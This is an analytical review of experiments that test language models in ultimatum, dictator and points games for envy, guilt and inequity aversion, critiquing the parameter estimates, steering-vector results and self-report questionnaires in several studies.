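A model that accepts 1 dollar out of 100 may lack envy. It may also be maximising its own payoff, in which case it should make selfish offers as a proposer. Or it may have learned in training to go along with what others suggest, whatever the payoffs. Most people who use chatbots want them to cooperate, and Araujo and Uhlig suspect that training on human ratings produced the most generous offers. No study has tested this by comparing the same model before and after such training.

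Standard ultimatum offers can't separate these explanations, because all of them predict that the model accepts. The choices in the table would separate them better. In the first, the responder gains nothing by accepting. In the second, a refusal pays both players 5, so accepting costs the responder money. The third has the same payoffs as the second, but nobody makes an offer and the model picks a division.

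| Choice | Cares only about own payoff | Envious (α above 0) | Values the other's gain (α below 0) | Tends to say yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept 0 while the other gets 100, or refuse and both get 0 | indifferent | refuses | accepts | accepts |
| Accept 3 while the other gets 97, or refuse and both get 5 | refuses | refuses | accepts | accepts |
| Pick 3 for oneself and 97 for the other, or 5 each | 5 each | 5 each | 3 and 97 | 5 each |

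The last column describes a player who normally looks after its own payoff but likes to agree to proposals. This player changes its choice when there is no offer to accept, whereas one who values the other's gain chooses the same way even if its α is only slightly negative (below about −0.02). Researchers could also reword the game so that the division goes ahead unless the responder objects. A player who cares only about payoffs would choose as before, but a model that tends to say yes might not.

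Ross and colleagues' prompts already included an offer of nothing, which is the first choice in the table but with a smaller pot. The other two choices would be just as easy to test. Comparing a model's answers before and after training on human ratings would then show whether that training is the cause.

The existing results suggest that the explanation differs between models. GPT-5 mini made low offers and accepted almost anything, like a player who cares only about money and expects others to do the same. GPT-4o also accepted almost anything, but it gave away half its money in the dictator game, so it was not just maximising its payoff. Llama 3.3 was willing to give away its own money but not its user's, which looks more like trained helpfulness. Any of these three explanations could explain why some models accepted 8 euros out of 40 under every personality.

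### What people do when a machine makes the unfair offer

People often punish unfair machines, even though a machine can't enjoy its winnings. This suggests that refusals express more than a dislike of being behind another person. *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm* (Eng and Yam, 2026) reports a series of experiments in which people judged machines capable of wrongdoing and punished them for it. *We'll pay to get revenge on an algorithm* (Dolan, 2026), a news article on the research, reports that the experiments had more than 6,000 participants, who gave up money to retaliate against unfair machines as often as against unfair people.

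In Eng and Yam's first main study, participants felt less strongly that justice had been done after punishing a machine than after punishing a person. Two later studies replicated only some of the findings, so Eng and Yam conclude that punishing machines does not consistently restore a sense of justice. According to Dolan, people felt more satisfied when the machine sounded hurt or promised to make fairer offers, which suggests that people punish partly to get a message across.

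Earlier experiments with ultimatum offers mostly had similar results. In *Ultimatum Bargaining*, Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues found that people generally treated human and algorithmic opponents alike, whether the algorithm imitated people, maximised its gains or came with no explanation. But participants were more willing to forgo money when a person would receive the algorithm's earnings. We would expect this if participants were envious, because otherwise there is no person to fall behind.

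Unlike some other studies, *fairness is based on quality not just quantity* found that people refused unfair offers more often when they came from a person than when they came from a computer. The offers were unfair because of the kind of coins a player received, not just the number. Some people still refused the computer's offers, which suggests that inequality itself mattered to them as well as the wish to punish someone.

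Teaching is another motive for refusing. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool had people respond to ultimatum offers. Those who believed they were training an AI gave up money to make it fairer. A person who refuses for this reason may not be envious, but the threshold formula would still give them a positive α.

The human benchmark is harder to interpret because an α estimated from people's refusals can reflect more than how much they mind being behind. It can also reflect a wish to punish unkindness, send a message or teach, and all of these motives can arise even when the opponent is a machine. A model with an α near zero may therefore differ from people in how readily it punishes as well as in how much it minds being behind.

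## A Federal Reserve study of models dividing money

A generous offer in an ultimatum game is hard to interpret because the proposer may simply fear a refusal. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), from the Federal Reserve Board, the Kansas City Fed and Stanford, tried to remove that fear by having ten open-weight models play a game in which a refusal costs the proposer nothing. Most of the models offered close to half in at least one version. The researchers fitted envy and guilt parameters to the offers and concluded that nearly all the models are more inequity-averse than people. The models do seem to split money equally more often than people do, but the strength of their guilt can't be determined from these offers, which also provide almost no information about envy.

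### The game and the offers

In the main game, Player A offers Player B a share of a pot. If B accepts, A keeps the rest. If B refuses, A keeps the whole pot. A selfish A therefore offers nothing. Even a very envious B has no reason to refuse, because refusing would widen the gap between them. Cook and colleagues call this a dictator game, although in the usual version the recipient has no choice.

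As a control, the study used a "pie game", in which Player A divides the pot into two accounts and Player B chooses which one to take. B will take the larger account, so a selfish A makes the two equal. Eight of the ten models played this game. Seven put between 49 and 53 per cent in the second account when advising Player A, and Mistral Small 3.1 put about 60 per cent there.

The pie game shows that the models could give a sensible answer in the required format. But a model that answers "half" whenever it has to divide a pot would also pass this control, so an equal split in the dictator game may not come from a concern for fairness. Only a model that offers less in the dictator game shows that it accounts for the difference in rules.

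Cook and colleagues worded the dictator game in three ways. The model advised Player A, played as Player A against an unnamed Player B, or divided a pot with the user. Each model gave 120 answers, some with a reason and some without. The table shows the offers the researchers' regressions imply for answers without a reason.

| Model | Advising Player A | Playing as Player A | Dividing with the user |
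|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% | 46% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 44% | 16% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 51% | 29% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30% | 44% | 36% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35% | 47% | 34% |
| Mistral v0.3 | 44% | 49% | 49% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 45% | 54% |
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 54% | 51% |

The size of the pot made almost no difference. The role made a large difference for three models. Llama 4 Scout and the two versions of Mistral Small offered about half when they played as Player A but recommended offering almost nothing.

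Cook and colleagues attribute this jump to the role. But the adviser prompt also included a reminder that Player A's objective was "to get the highest possible number of points", and the other two prompts didn't mention an objective. With that objective, offering nothing is the correct advice. The role may still matter by itself, since Llama 3.3 also gave away far more of its own money than of a user's in Araujo and Uhlig's ultimatum games. Running the adviser prompt without the reminder would separate the effect of the role from that of the stated objective.

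The reminder makes some of the even splits look less like guilt. OLMo 2, Phi 4 and Mistral v0.3 were told that the player wanted as many points as possible, yet they recommended offering 44 to 53 per cent. They were also not dividing their own money. They may have put fairness above the player's stated goal, misunderstood the rules, or given their usual answer to a question about dividing a pot.

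Cook and colleagues also suggest that models make fair offers because training taught them to please users. If so, offers should be highest when the user is the recipient. Maverick fits this pattern, and so does Phi 4 to a lesser extent. But Mistral Small 3.1 offered the user 16 per cent and Player B 44 per cent, and Mistral Small 3.2 showed a similar gap.

### Worrying about a harmless refusal

Some of the models' reasons would make sense only in the ultimatum game. Phi 4 justified a 40 per cent offer by writing that offers of around 40 to 50 per cent "are commonly accepted". Gemma 3 explained a very low offer as a bet that the user would "accept something rather than nothing". Mistral Small 3.1, answering as an accountant called Kathleen, noted that a refusal would leave it with the whole pot. It then chose 45 per cent, partly so that both sides would have "an incentive to accept the offer".

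Player A doesn't need B to accept, and earns more if B refuses. If the models' stated reasons reflect what determined their offers, some of the even splits come from the caution that the researchers wanted to rule out. Stated reasons are weak evidence of what determined an offer, but the prompts do make it easy to think that A needs B to accept. Two of the three call the task a "bargaining game", and all three let the recipient accept or reject.

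A plain dictator game, in which the recipient cannot accept or reject the split, avoids this problem. In *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025), Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues tested eight other models on the game in ten neutral wordings, and most of the models usually split the money equally. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B gave away 46 per cent on average. Both papers cite a meta-analysis by Christoph Engel in which people gave about 28 per cent. Many models therefore give more than people do, even when the recipient cannot refuse.

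In *Persona Vectors in Games*, however, Sun and Zhang (2026) found that Qwen2.5-7B gave an average of only 15 dollars out of 100. Einwiller and colleagues also found this model more self-interested than the others they tested.

### How the researchers estimated envy and guilt

Cook and colleagues use α for the parameter that multiplies the dictator's own lead, which is β here, and β for the one that multiplies the recipient's lead, which is α here. With the letters swapped back, a dictator who offers a share p of a pot of 1 values the outcome at

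v(p) = (1 − p) − β·max(1 − 2p, 0) − α·max(2p − 1, 0).

Guilt lowers the value of offers below one half, and envy lowers the value of offers above it. With a guilt weight of β = 1.5, for example, keeping everything is worth 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, while an even split is worth 0.5.

A model doesn't always give the same answer, so the researchers add a random amount to the value of each possible offer. They assume that the model picks the offer with the highest total. A noise parameter, λ, sets the size of the random amounts. For the kind of randomness they chose, the probability of offering p is

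e^(v(p)/λ) ÷ (the sum of e^(v(i)/λ) over every possible offer i),

where the possible offers go up in steps of a tenth. When λ is small, the model nearly always chooses the offer it values most. When λ is large, its choice is close to random. The researchers then search for the values of β, α and λ that make the observed offers most probable, a method called maximum likelihood.

The study reports its estimates as natural logarithms. OLMo 2's guilt parameter, for example, is listed as 1.303, so its actual value is e^1.303, or 3.68. The table gives the converted estimates for six models.

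| | β (guilt) | α (envy) |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 3.68 | 1.10 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.59 | 2.29 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 2.32 | 1.75 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1.53 | 2.09 |
| Phi 4 | 1.48 | 1.82 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.17 | 3.30 |
| People, according to Cook and colleagues | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| People, according to the source they cite | 0.29 | 0.43 |

Gemma 3 has no estimate because its offers never varied. Scout's estimates are very uncertain, and its β ranges from about 1.1 to 6.2 within one standard error.

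The two rows for people should match, because Cook and colleagues took their human figures from Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), *Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates*, an early version of the meta-analysis discussed above. But the 0.42 they compare with the models' guilt is that paper's average for envy. They probably mixed up the letters, since Nunnari and Pozzi use α for envy. This doesn't explain the other figure, 0.49, which is well above the source's average for guilt. Correcting the mistake makes the headline result look stronger, because the human guilt average falls from 0.42 to 0.29. At face value, OLMo 2's guilt would then be almost 13 times the average person's.

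### Why the offers don't determine the parameters

The problem with the headline is that very different parameters predict exactly the same offers. Below one half, raising the offer by one unit changes its value by 2β − 1. Above one half, it lowers the value by 1 + 2α. The probability formula divides these values by λ, so the offers depend on only two quantities:

(2β − 1)/λ and (1 + 2α)/λ.

The data can determine these two quantities, but not the three parameters inside them. A smaller λ gives the same result if β and α are also smaller. The table shows the published values for two models alongside other values that leave the probability of every offer unchanged.

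| | β (guilt) | α (envy) | λ (noise) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, published | 3.68 | 1.10 | 0.37 |
| OLMo 2, equally good fit | 1.78 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, published | 0.17 | 3.30 | 0.38 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, equally good fit | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

OLMo 2's envy could be higher or lower than the human average. Maverick's offers are as consistent with a guilt parameter above the human average as with one close to zero. Cook and colleagues nevertheless make Maverick the only exception to their main finding, because its guilt appears to be close to zero.

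The researchers calculated standard errors by bootstrapping, which means repeating the estimation on random resamples of the answers, and they report fairly small errors for most models. These errors indicate how much the estimates depend on which answers the researchers happened to collect, but not which other parameter values would fit the same answers equally well.

The researchers also argue that λ is small, and that the Fehr-Schmidt formula therefore explains the models' choices well. The published values of λ range from 0.25 to 0.38, on a scale where the whole pot is 1. With Mistral Small 3.1's values, the formula predicts that fewer than half of the model's answers will be exactly even splits. λ also can't be judged separately from the other two parameters.

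The offers show whether β is above or below 0.5, the point at which a dictator in this formula switches from keeping everything to splitting equally. Eight of the nine models with estimates are above 0.5. So were 33 of the 61 people that Blanco and colleagues analysed at Royal Holloway, so a β above 0.5 wouldn't make the models unusual. To find out whether a model has more guilt than those people, researchers would need choices that distinguish a β of 0.6 from one of 3.

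One way is to let the model destroy money. If it can either keep 60 while the other player has 40, or give up 20 so that both have 40, it should give up the 20 only if its β is above 1. According to the published estimates, eight models would. None of the human estimates collected in Nunnari and Pozzi's early version is above 1, although some of the methods behind them can't produce a higher value.

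Envy is even harder to infer from giving, because a selfish dictator with no envy would also avoid giving away more than half. Maverick seldom offered anything close to half, so its high α comes from a range of offers, those above half, that it almost never made. Researchers rarely estimate people's α this way. Of the 28 studies in Nunnari and Pozzi's early version, only one used a standard dictator game.

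A dictator who gives away more than half provides some information about envy. In the Fehr-Schmidt formula, this player must have an α below −0.5, because giving away each unit past half has to benefit the player more than keeping it. Einwiller and colleagues found that Grok 3 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3 70B often gave away most of the money. Taken at face value, this is the opposite of envy. Cook and colleagues could not have found this pattern, because they estimated the parameter as a logarithm, which keeps it positive, so their method has to treat any offer above one half as noise.

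The estimates also fit only some of the prompts. Mistral Small 3.1's published values imply an average offer of about 43 per cent, which matches its offers as Player A but not the 16 per cent it offered the user. The same method applied to its offers to the user would give a β below 0.5. The offers can establish only whether β is above or below 0.5, and even that depends on the prompt's wording.

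### Persona prompts

Cook and colleagues then tried to shift the models' offers in three ways, starting with personas. They took 60 fictional profiles from Nemotron-Personas, a collection that NVIDIA designed to resemble the US population. Each profile described someone's character and listed details such as age, occupation and home town. The researchers collected about 25,000 answers from each of seven models.

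The choice of persona and its position in the prompt together accounted for 65 per cent of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but less than 6 per cent for every other model. Gemma 3 offered the user nothing without a persona and more with one. Moving the persona description between the system message, which sets a model's general instructions, and the user's message changed Gemma 3's average offer by about 18 percentage points, compared with 3 points or less for the other models.

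These percentages measure only differences between personas. If every persona had raised a model's offers by 20 points, the choice of persona would have explained none of the variation. Most models therefore treated a secretary from Dallas, Georgia, much like an accountant, but having a persona at all could still have changed their offers.

The profiles also contained little information about how generous each person was. When Zhang and colleagues changed a single word in the prompt for Llama-3.1-8B, the model gave 49 per cent as a "generous" decision maker and 22 per cent as a "selfish" one. With neither word, it gave 46 per cent, so "generous" had little room to raise the amount. The ruthless personality used by Ferraz and colleagues also sharply reduced even splits in the ultimatum game. Cook and colleagues' conclusion that personas have a limited effect therefore applies to demographic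 profiles, but not to instructions that name the trait.

### The same payoffs in another setting

In their second method, "prompt masking", the researchers keep the payoffs but describe a different situation. In one version, a currency trader can offer a buyer a discount, which corresponds to the offer in the game. If the buyer refuses, the trader sells at the full market price. In another version, someone back from Japan can sell leftover yen to a friend or an acquaintance at a discount. In two more, a landlord can reduce a tenant's rent.

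The table compares offers in the original game with discounts in the rent and yen versions. The ranges cover the different wordings and again come from the regressions for answers given without a reason.

| Model | Dictator game | Rent | Yen |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 51–54% | 6–22% | 15–40% |
| Phi 4 | 45–54% | 6–16% | 37–53% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30–44% | 23% | 14–31% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 34–47% | 26–28% | 12–24% |
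| Gemma 3 | 0% | 12–13% | 0% |

Offers mostly fell, in some cases by more than 40 points. Offers from the two Llama 4 models dropped to zero in both the trading and the yen versions. But Phi 4's offers barely changed in some of the yen prompts, and Gemma 3 offered more in the rent versions. The drops also show that OLMo 2 and Phi 4 don't answer "half" to every question about dividing money.

Cook and colleagues link the drops to social distance, because people give less to strangers than to people they know. But selling yen to a best friend instead of an acquaintance changed the discount by at most about 2 points. Based on the models' written reasoning, they also suggest that the new settings stop the models from recalling research on dictator and ultimatum games.

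Another, simpler possible explanation is that an equal split is no longer the fair outcome. Fehr and Schmidt chose equality as their standard for laboratory participants who enter as equals. A trader who already owns the currency does nothing unfair by selling it at the market price, and a 50 per cent discount would be a very large gift. A person who shows strong guilt in the dictator game might well offer no discount either. The researchers had no human answers to the masked versions, so the drops don't show that the models' fairness is more fragile than people's.

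In one of the rent versions, a tenant asks how much of a reduction the landlord is likely to offer, so the model's answer is a prediction about the landlord rather than a preference.

### Control vectors

The third method changes the model's internal state instead of the description of the game. It adds a control vector to the model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text, to push its answers towards a concept. To find the vector, Cook and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts that differed by a few words, such as "rationally optimizing agent" and "fair and equitable agent", and recorded the activations for each prompt. They used the differences within the pairs to calculate the vector, then added a multiple of it to the activations while the model was making its choice.

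All the pairs used the currency-trading version, but the vector also worked in the original dictator game. Pushing towards self-interest moved offers towards zero, and pushing towards fairness moved them towards half. Even Gemma 3 made more equal offers, though only at extreme strengths. The researchers graph about 100 answers at each strength but don't report average changes.

Sun and Zhang do give averages for a similar experiment. They built an "altruism" vector from Qwen2.5-7B's answers to 50 moral dilemmas, none of which had to involve a game. Adding it raised the model's average gift from $15 to as much as $55 out of $100. Subtracting it had a weak effect, and at high strengths made the gifts larger again. Sun and Zhang suggest that selfishness may not simply be the opposite of altruism inside the model. Very strong steering in either direction also made the answers less coherent, and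 some switched between English and Chinese.

The model's language sometimes changed more than its choices. In a game about compensating someone for an earlier loss, another model rated how altruistic the answers sounded. Those ratings tripled, but the payments rose by only half.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a single direction in a model's activations affects its choices in several games. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down activations into simpler features, to find the features that differed most between the "generous" and "selfish" prompts. When they ran the generous prompt but gave one group of these features their values from the selfish prompt, giving fell by 10 points. Replacing the same number of other features lowered it by less than 1 point.

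The researchers then made a steering vector from the dictator game and applied it to other games. In a trust game, where a player can invest money with someone who may return some of it, steering toward generosity raised investment from 16 to 43 per cent, and steering the other way cut it to 3 per cent. In the ultimatum game, steering toward generosity raised both proposers' offers and the smallest offer responders would accept.

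The increase in responders' demands is the most relevant result for envy. A vector that only made the model care more about the other player should have lowered them. In the Fehr-Schmidt formula, higher demands imply a higher α and larger gifts in the dictator game imply a higher β, so the vector seems to strengthen both sides of inequity aversion. The human estimates of α and β in Nunnari and Pozzi's early version were not significantly correlated.

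A vector that pushes the model towards answering "half" would have much the same effects. Zhang and colleagues checked that their vector didn't change answers to three short number puzzles, but none of the puzzles involved dividing anything. A better check would be to ask the model to divide a budget between two of its own projects, where concern for another player couldn't affect the answer.

### Whether inequity aversion is a trait of the model

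We would normally call inequity aversion a trait if it persists when nothing relevant has changed. Some of the shifts in these studies are compatible with a trait because the situation did change in a relevant way. An adviser who knows that the player wants points should recommend a lower offer, and a trader has different obligations from someone sharing a windfall. The shifts caused by control vectors are also compatible with a trait, since a trait can be real even if someone can alter it by changing the model's internal activations. If anything, the same vector shifting choices in several games suggests that those choices have something in common.

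The models' choices were also consistent in one respect, since the size of the pot barely affected their offers in the original dictator game. In a separate job-search task that tested patience, Cook and colleagues found that the models' preferences were less consistent and harder to steer.

The stronger evidence against a trait is that some models' choices shift with changes that should make no difference. Einwiller and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash gave away far more when the prompt called the currency "BTC" instead of "Bitcoin". In the yen version of Cook and colleagues' game, asking OLMo 2 for a reason lowered its discount by 21 points. Other models were much steadier, and Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3 stayed close to an even split across nearly all the amounts, units and wordings Einwiller and colleagues tested.

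For the less steady models, a single β describes the model only under a particular prompt, so a range across neutral wordings would be more informative. Mistral Small 3.1's average offer, for example, ran from 16 per cent when it divided the pot with the user to 44 per cent when it played as Player A. The human average of 28 per cent is between the two.

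## How models choose when another model may do better

Dictators rarely end up with less than the other player, so their offers provide little information about envy. *neuralFOMO* (Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues, 2025) tested envy more directly with a points game in which a model could get the most points only by letting another model get even more. Several of the eight models tested gave up a point to stay ahead. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) found what looks like the opposite. Five newer models often gave up part of their own work so that another model could finish its tasks. But the studies put the models in different positions. In the points game, a model chose whether to be ahead or behind in a 100-point evaluation, while in the later study it started with everything and the other model had nothing.

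### A points game against another model

In each conversation, a model saw four options, A to D, each with a number of points for itself and for another model. It chose one and explained its choice, including the effect on the other model. It was then told that it was ahead or behind, by a small or large margin, and could switch. Finally, it was told which option the other model had chosen and could switch again, although the other model never played.

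The four status cues and four assumed choices made 16 scenarios. The researchers ran each scenario with all 56 pairings of one model with another, which produced 896 conversations for each of the three payoff tables. The numbers in brackets show the model's lead over the other model.

| Option | "Constant gap" | "Increasing gap" | "Decreasing gap" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 and 7 (−2) | 5 and 7 (−2) | 5 and 9 (−4) |
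| B | 4 and 2 (+2) | 4 and 1 (+3) | 4 and 1 (+3) |
| C | 1 and −1 (+2) | 2 and −2 (+4) | 1 and −2 (+3) |
| D | −3 and −5 (+2) | −1 and −6 (+5) | −3 and −4 (+1) |

Ramamoorthy and colleagues describe Llama 4 Maverick as the most envious model, because it lowered the other model's score even when doing so lost it points. They describe Mistral Small 3.2 as consistently cooperative. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 kept choosing option B in the first two tables and gave ethical reasons for it. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash adapted to the other model's choices, and Grok 3 mini tried to maximize its own points. In one transcript, a Qwen3 model switched from a cooperative choice to a spiteful one after seeing an aggressive move.

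The tables don't match their descriptions. In the "constant gap" table, option A leaves the model 2 points behind, while every other option puts it 2 ahead. In the "increasing gap" table, the model's own points fall from 5 to −1 between options A and D, while its lead grows from −2 to 5. The researchers describe the opposite pattern, in which options that give the model more points also give it a larger lead, so a selfish model and a competitive one would make the same choice.

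The "decreasing gap" table is supposed to make the model choose between earning more points and having a larger lead. But B gives more points than C or D and at least as large a lead, so the two aims conflict only over A. The descriptions of these two tables would fit better if they were swapped.

### One point for the model, five for its rival

In the "constant gap" table, choosing B instead of A costs the model one point and the other model five. By the Fehr-Schmidt formula, A is worth 5 − 2α and B is worth 4 − 2β. A player therefore takes B only if

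4 − 2β > 5 − 2α, that is, if α − β > 0.5.

A selfish player would choose A, and so would a player who wants the highest total, because A gives the two players 12 points in all and B gives 6. A wish for equality can't explain choosing B either, because A leaves the player 2 points behind and B leaves them 2 points ahead. A player who chooses B must mind being behind much more than being ahead, or else enjoy being ahead.

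The paper lists two choices of B as examples of non-envious reasoning, but GPT-5 mini turned down A because the other model would gain more, "leaving me worse off comparatively". Claude 3.7 Sonnet described A as the option "where I would disadvantage myself significantly", although A gives it the most points. Elsewhere the researchers recognise that Claude and DeepSeek maximised their relative advantage by choosing B, but they treat the same choice by Mistral Small as a sign of fairness.

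One of their examples of envy has the opposite problem. In the "decreasing gap" table, DeepSeek switched to D after learning that the other model had chosen it. Compared with B, D gives DeepSeek 7 fewer points and shrinks its lead from 3 to 1, which is worthwhile only for a player with a guilt parameter (β) above 3.5. DeepSeek's β was probably not that high. It wrote that D would leave a one-point difference "in their favor", but the difference was in its own favour, because its score of −3 was higher than the other model's −4.

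In the Qwen transcript, the model switches from A to C and gives up 4 points. The researchers discuss this switch with the "constant gap" table. If it happened there, neither envy nor a competitive preference explains it, because B would have given the same lead and 3 more points than C. No values of α and β make C or D the best choice in that table. A player who picks either one may want the other player to have few points regardless of who is ahead, or may have made a mistake.

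In the "increasing gap" table, C and D do increase the player's lead, but moving from B to C gives up 2 points to add 1 to the lead, and moving from C to D gives up 3 more to add another 1. A competitive player would have to value each point of lead at more than 2 points of its own to choose C, and at more than 3 to choose D. The researchers say Llama 4 Maverick imposed heavy penalties on its rival in this table. If Llama understood the payoffs, that would be the strongest sign of a competitive preference in the game.

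The status cues could have separated envy from competition. Suppose the points add to a running score, as the cues imply, and the model is too far behind for any option to let it catch up. Choosing B over A in the "constant gap" table then loses the model 1 point but reduces its deficit by 4, so a player would choose B if α is above 0.25. If the model is far ahead, the same 1-point loss extends its lead by 4, so a player would choose B only if β is below −0.25, which means the player likes being ahead.

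A model that chose B when behind and A when ahead would be envious but not competitive. Ramamoorthy and colleagues average their scores over turns and scenarios, which would hide this pattern. They write that Llama became more aggressive when it was behind, but they don't compare its choices under the different cues.

### The three scores

The researchers calculate three scores, each meant to run from 0 to 1:

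- "self-first" (T1) = (highest own payoff − own payoff) ÷ (highest own payoff − lowest own payoff)
- "gap-focus" (T2) = ½ + ½ × (lead ÷ largest possible lead)
- "peer-reduce" (T3) = (highest payoff for the other − the other's payoff) ÷ (highest payoff for the other − lowest payoff for the other)

The paper describes the "self-first" score as a measure of how much a model prioritises its own points, but the score rises as the model gives points up. In the "constant gap" table, a purely selfish model would always choose A and score 0, while a model that always chose D, and lost 3 points each time, would score 1. The published results confirm this, since choosing B gives up 1 point out of a range of 8 and the paper reports 0.125 for the models that always chose B.

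T1 therefore measures how much a model sacrifices, which can be a sign of envy when the sacrifice also hurts someone who is ahead. But the researchers interpret a high T1 as self-interest. They write that Llama 4 Maverick showed more self-interest than other models, when it was in fact giving up more of its own points. If its score in the "constant gap" table was above 0.125, it must sometimes have chosen C or D, the two options that no values of α and β can explain in that table.

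The scores also change from table to table even when the model makes the same choice. This table shows the scores a model would get if it always chose B.

| Table | T1 ("self-first") | T2 ("gap-focus") | T3 ("peer-reduce") |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Constant gap" | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| "Increasing gap" | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| "Decreasing gap" | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.62 |

Ramamoorthy and colleagues report that the models' focus on relative advantage fell in the "increasing gap" table and rose again in the "decreasing gap" table, where efforts to reduce the other's score also peaked. A model that never changed its answer would produce both trends. The researchers also interpret the lower T2 of Claude and DeepSeek in the "increasing gap" table as less concern for relative gains, although both models still chose B.

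Mistral Small's profile is hard to reconcile with these formulas. The researchers write that in the "constant gap" table it reliably chose B and had the lowest scores on all three measures. But a model that always chose B would have a T2 of 1.00, the highest possible. Either Mistral chose A fairly often, or its T2 was not low. Counts of how often each model chose each option would settle this and be more useful than the scores.

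### What models report about their own envy

Ramamoorthy and colleagues also gave eight models four questionnaires designed for people, reworded to ask about other models instead of other people. The first asks about benign envy, which motivates self-improvement, and malicious envy, which involves resentment or a wish to pull the other down.

| Questionnaire | What the model rates | Scale | Results |
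|---|---|---|---|
| Benign and Malicious Envy Scale | 5 statements of each kind | 1 to 6 | benign: averages above 4.0; malicious: about 3.2 to 4.6 |
| Domain-Specific Envy Scale | 11 statements about another model doing better | 1 to 7 | averages from 4.73 to 6.73 |
| Work Envy Appraisal Scale | 10 workplace situations, as a challenge and as a threat | 1 to 7 | average correlation with human factor loadings: −0.80 for challenge, −0.31 for threat |
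| Sibling Inventory of Differential Experience | which of two "siblings" better fits each of 10 traits | −2 to 2 | mostly positive, favouring the model itself |

People report much less malicious envy than these models did. In *Your Co-author Received 150 Citations*, people answered two statements about each kind of envy from the same scale, averaging 3.68 for benign envy and 2.34 for malicious envy. *The Development and Validation of Measurement Scales of Upward State Social Comparison* reports similar averages, 3.59 and 2.25, for envy people had felt while using social media.

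Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5 mini rated the two kinds of statement almost alike. They may be as resentful as they are ambitious, or they may tend to agree with statements regardless of their content. Adding statements with the opposite meaning, such as "I am glad when another model does better", would help distinguish between these explanations.

The wording of the Domain-Specific Envy Scale encourages strong answers. One statement that models rate is that it is "hard to bear" that GPT-5 mini is the more intelligent model. Gemini 2.0 Flash responded that the "audacity of a lesser model surpassing me is infuriating". The prompt asks for a short reflection as well as a rating, and a model that treats this as a writing task will write as a jealous character. The paper's introduction reports that models mostly deny envy when asked directly, which is hard to reconcile with averages of up to 6.73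 out of 7.

The results for the Work Envy Appraisal Scale don't support the researchers' conclusion that models "fail to channel envy into constructive self-improvement". They base it on a negative correlation between the models' factor loadings and people's. A factor loading measures how closely the answers to one item go with a common factor behind the answers, not how highly anyone rates the item. The negative correlation therefore means that the items fit together differently for models. The human loadings also come from differences between people, whereas repeated answers from one model vary mostly by chance or with the model named in the prompt.

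Llama 4 Maverick's threat pattern was the furthest from the human one, with a correlation of −0.68. The researchers also describe it as the model most sensitive to threats in the way people are, because its correlation was the largest in absolute size, but that correlation is negative. With ten items, a correlation must be beyond about ±0.65 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. Llama's is the only threat correlation that reaches that level, and it was one of eight.

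The sibling questionnaire measures how favourably a model compares itself with an imagined sibling, for example on who starts fights or lets others down more often. Grok 3 mini, DeepSeek and Qwen rated themselves most favourably, which the paper calls narcissism. This differs from envy, because a model can rate itself highly without choosing to take anything from a rival. Gemini gave the most modest self-ratings, though it gave the clearest malicious answers on the Domain-Specific Envy Scale.

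Nor do the self-reports match how the models played:

- GPT-5 mini gave the highest envy ratings, from 6.27 to 6.73, but had middling scores in the points game. In Araujo and Uhlig's ultimatum games, it would accept almost any offer.
- Llama 4 Maverick, the most envious player according to the researchers, had only moderate ratings.
- Mistral Small, the supposedly cooperative player, had ratings as high as 6.36.

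For Claude, the comparison isn't possible, because a Haiku model answered the questionnaires and Claude 3.7 Sonnet played the game.

*The Personality Illusion* (2025) found the same mismatch for personality in general. Models' self-reported traits did not consistently predict their behaviour in other tasks, and where the two were related, the relationship often differed from the one seen in people. This could mean that questionnaires designed for people don't suit models.

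*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested that explanation with 300 statements about things language models do, such as refusing too often or adding unwanted disclaimers. Twenty-five models answered them 30 times each. The answers were consistent enough to form five reliable traits, but their average correlation with people's ratings of the models' behaviour was only 0.09. The exception was verbosity, at 0.40. A scale can therefore be reliable and designed for models without predicting what they do. None of this research measured envy, but it gives little reason to trust an envy questionnaire over the choices models make.

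### Newer models giving up their own work

Cassel and colleagues tested five models released in 2026 in seven simulated work settings. They looked for "welfare regard", meaning consideration for how an action might benefit or harm another model for its own sake. Some of the behaviors they measured, such as comforting another model, required almost no sacrifice. But in three settings, one model had just enough of some resource for its own work, and a second model could do nothing unless the first gave some up.

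In the first scenario, the model had six 18-minute computing jobs that filled a shared queue until a deadline, and the other model had six 3-minute jobs waiting behind them. In the second, the model had 48,000 units of capacity for six batches of software tests, and the other model had 12 small batches that needed 12,000 units in total. In the third, two purchasing desks served one department. The model had $12,382 and a shopping list costing $12,245, and the other model had no money and a list costing $1,987.

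| Model | Share of its own jobs given up | Sessions in which it gave capacity | Sessions in which it gave money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 34% | 88% | 19% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23% | 95% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19% | 36% | 26% |
| Kimi K3 | 18% | 98% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16% | 86% | 8% |

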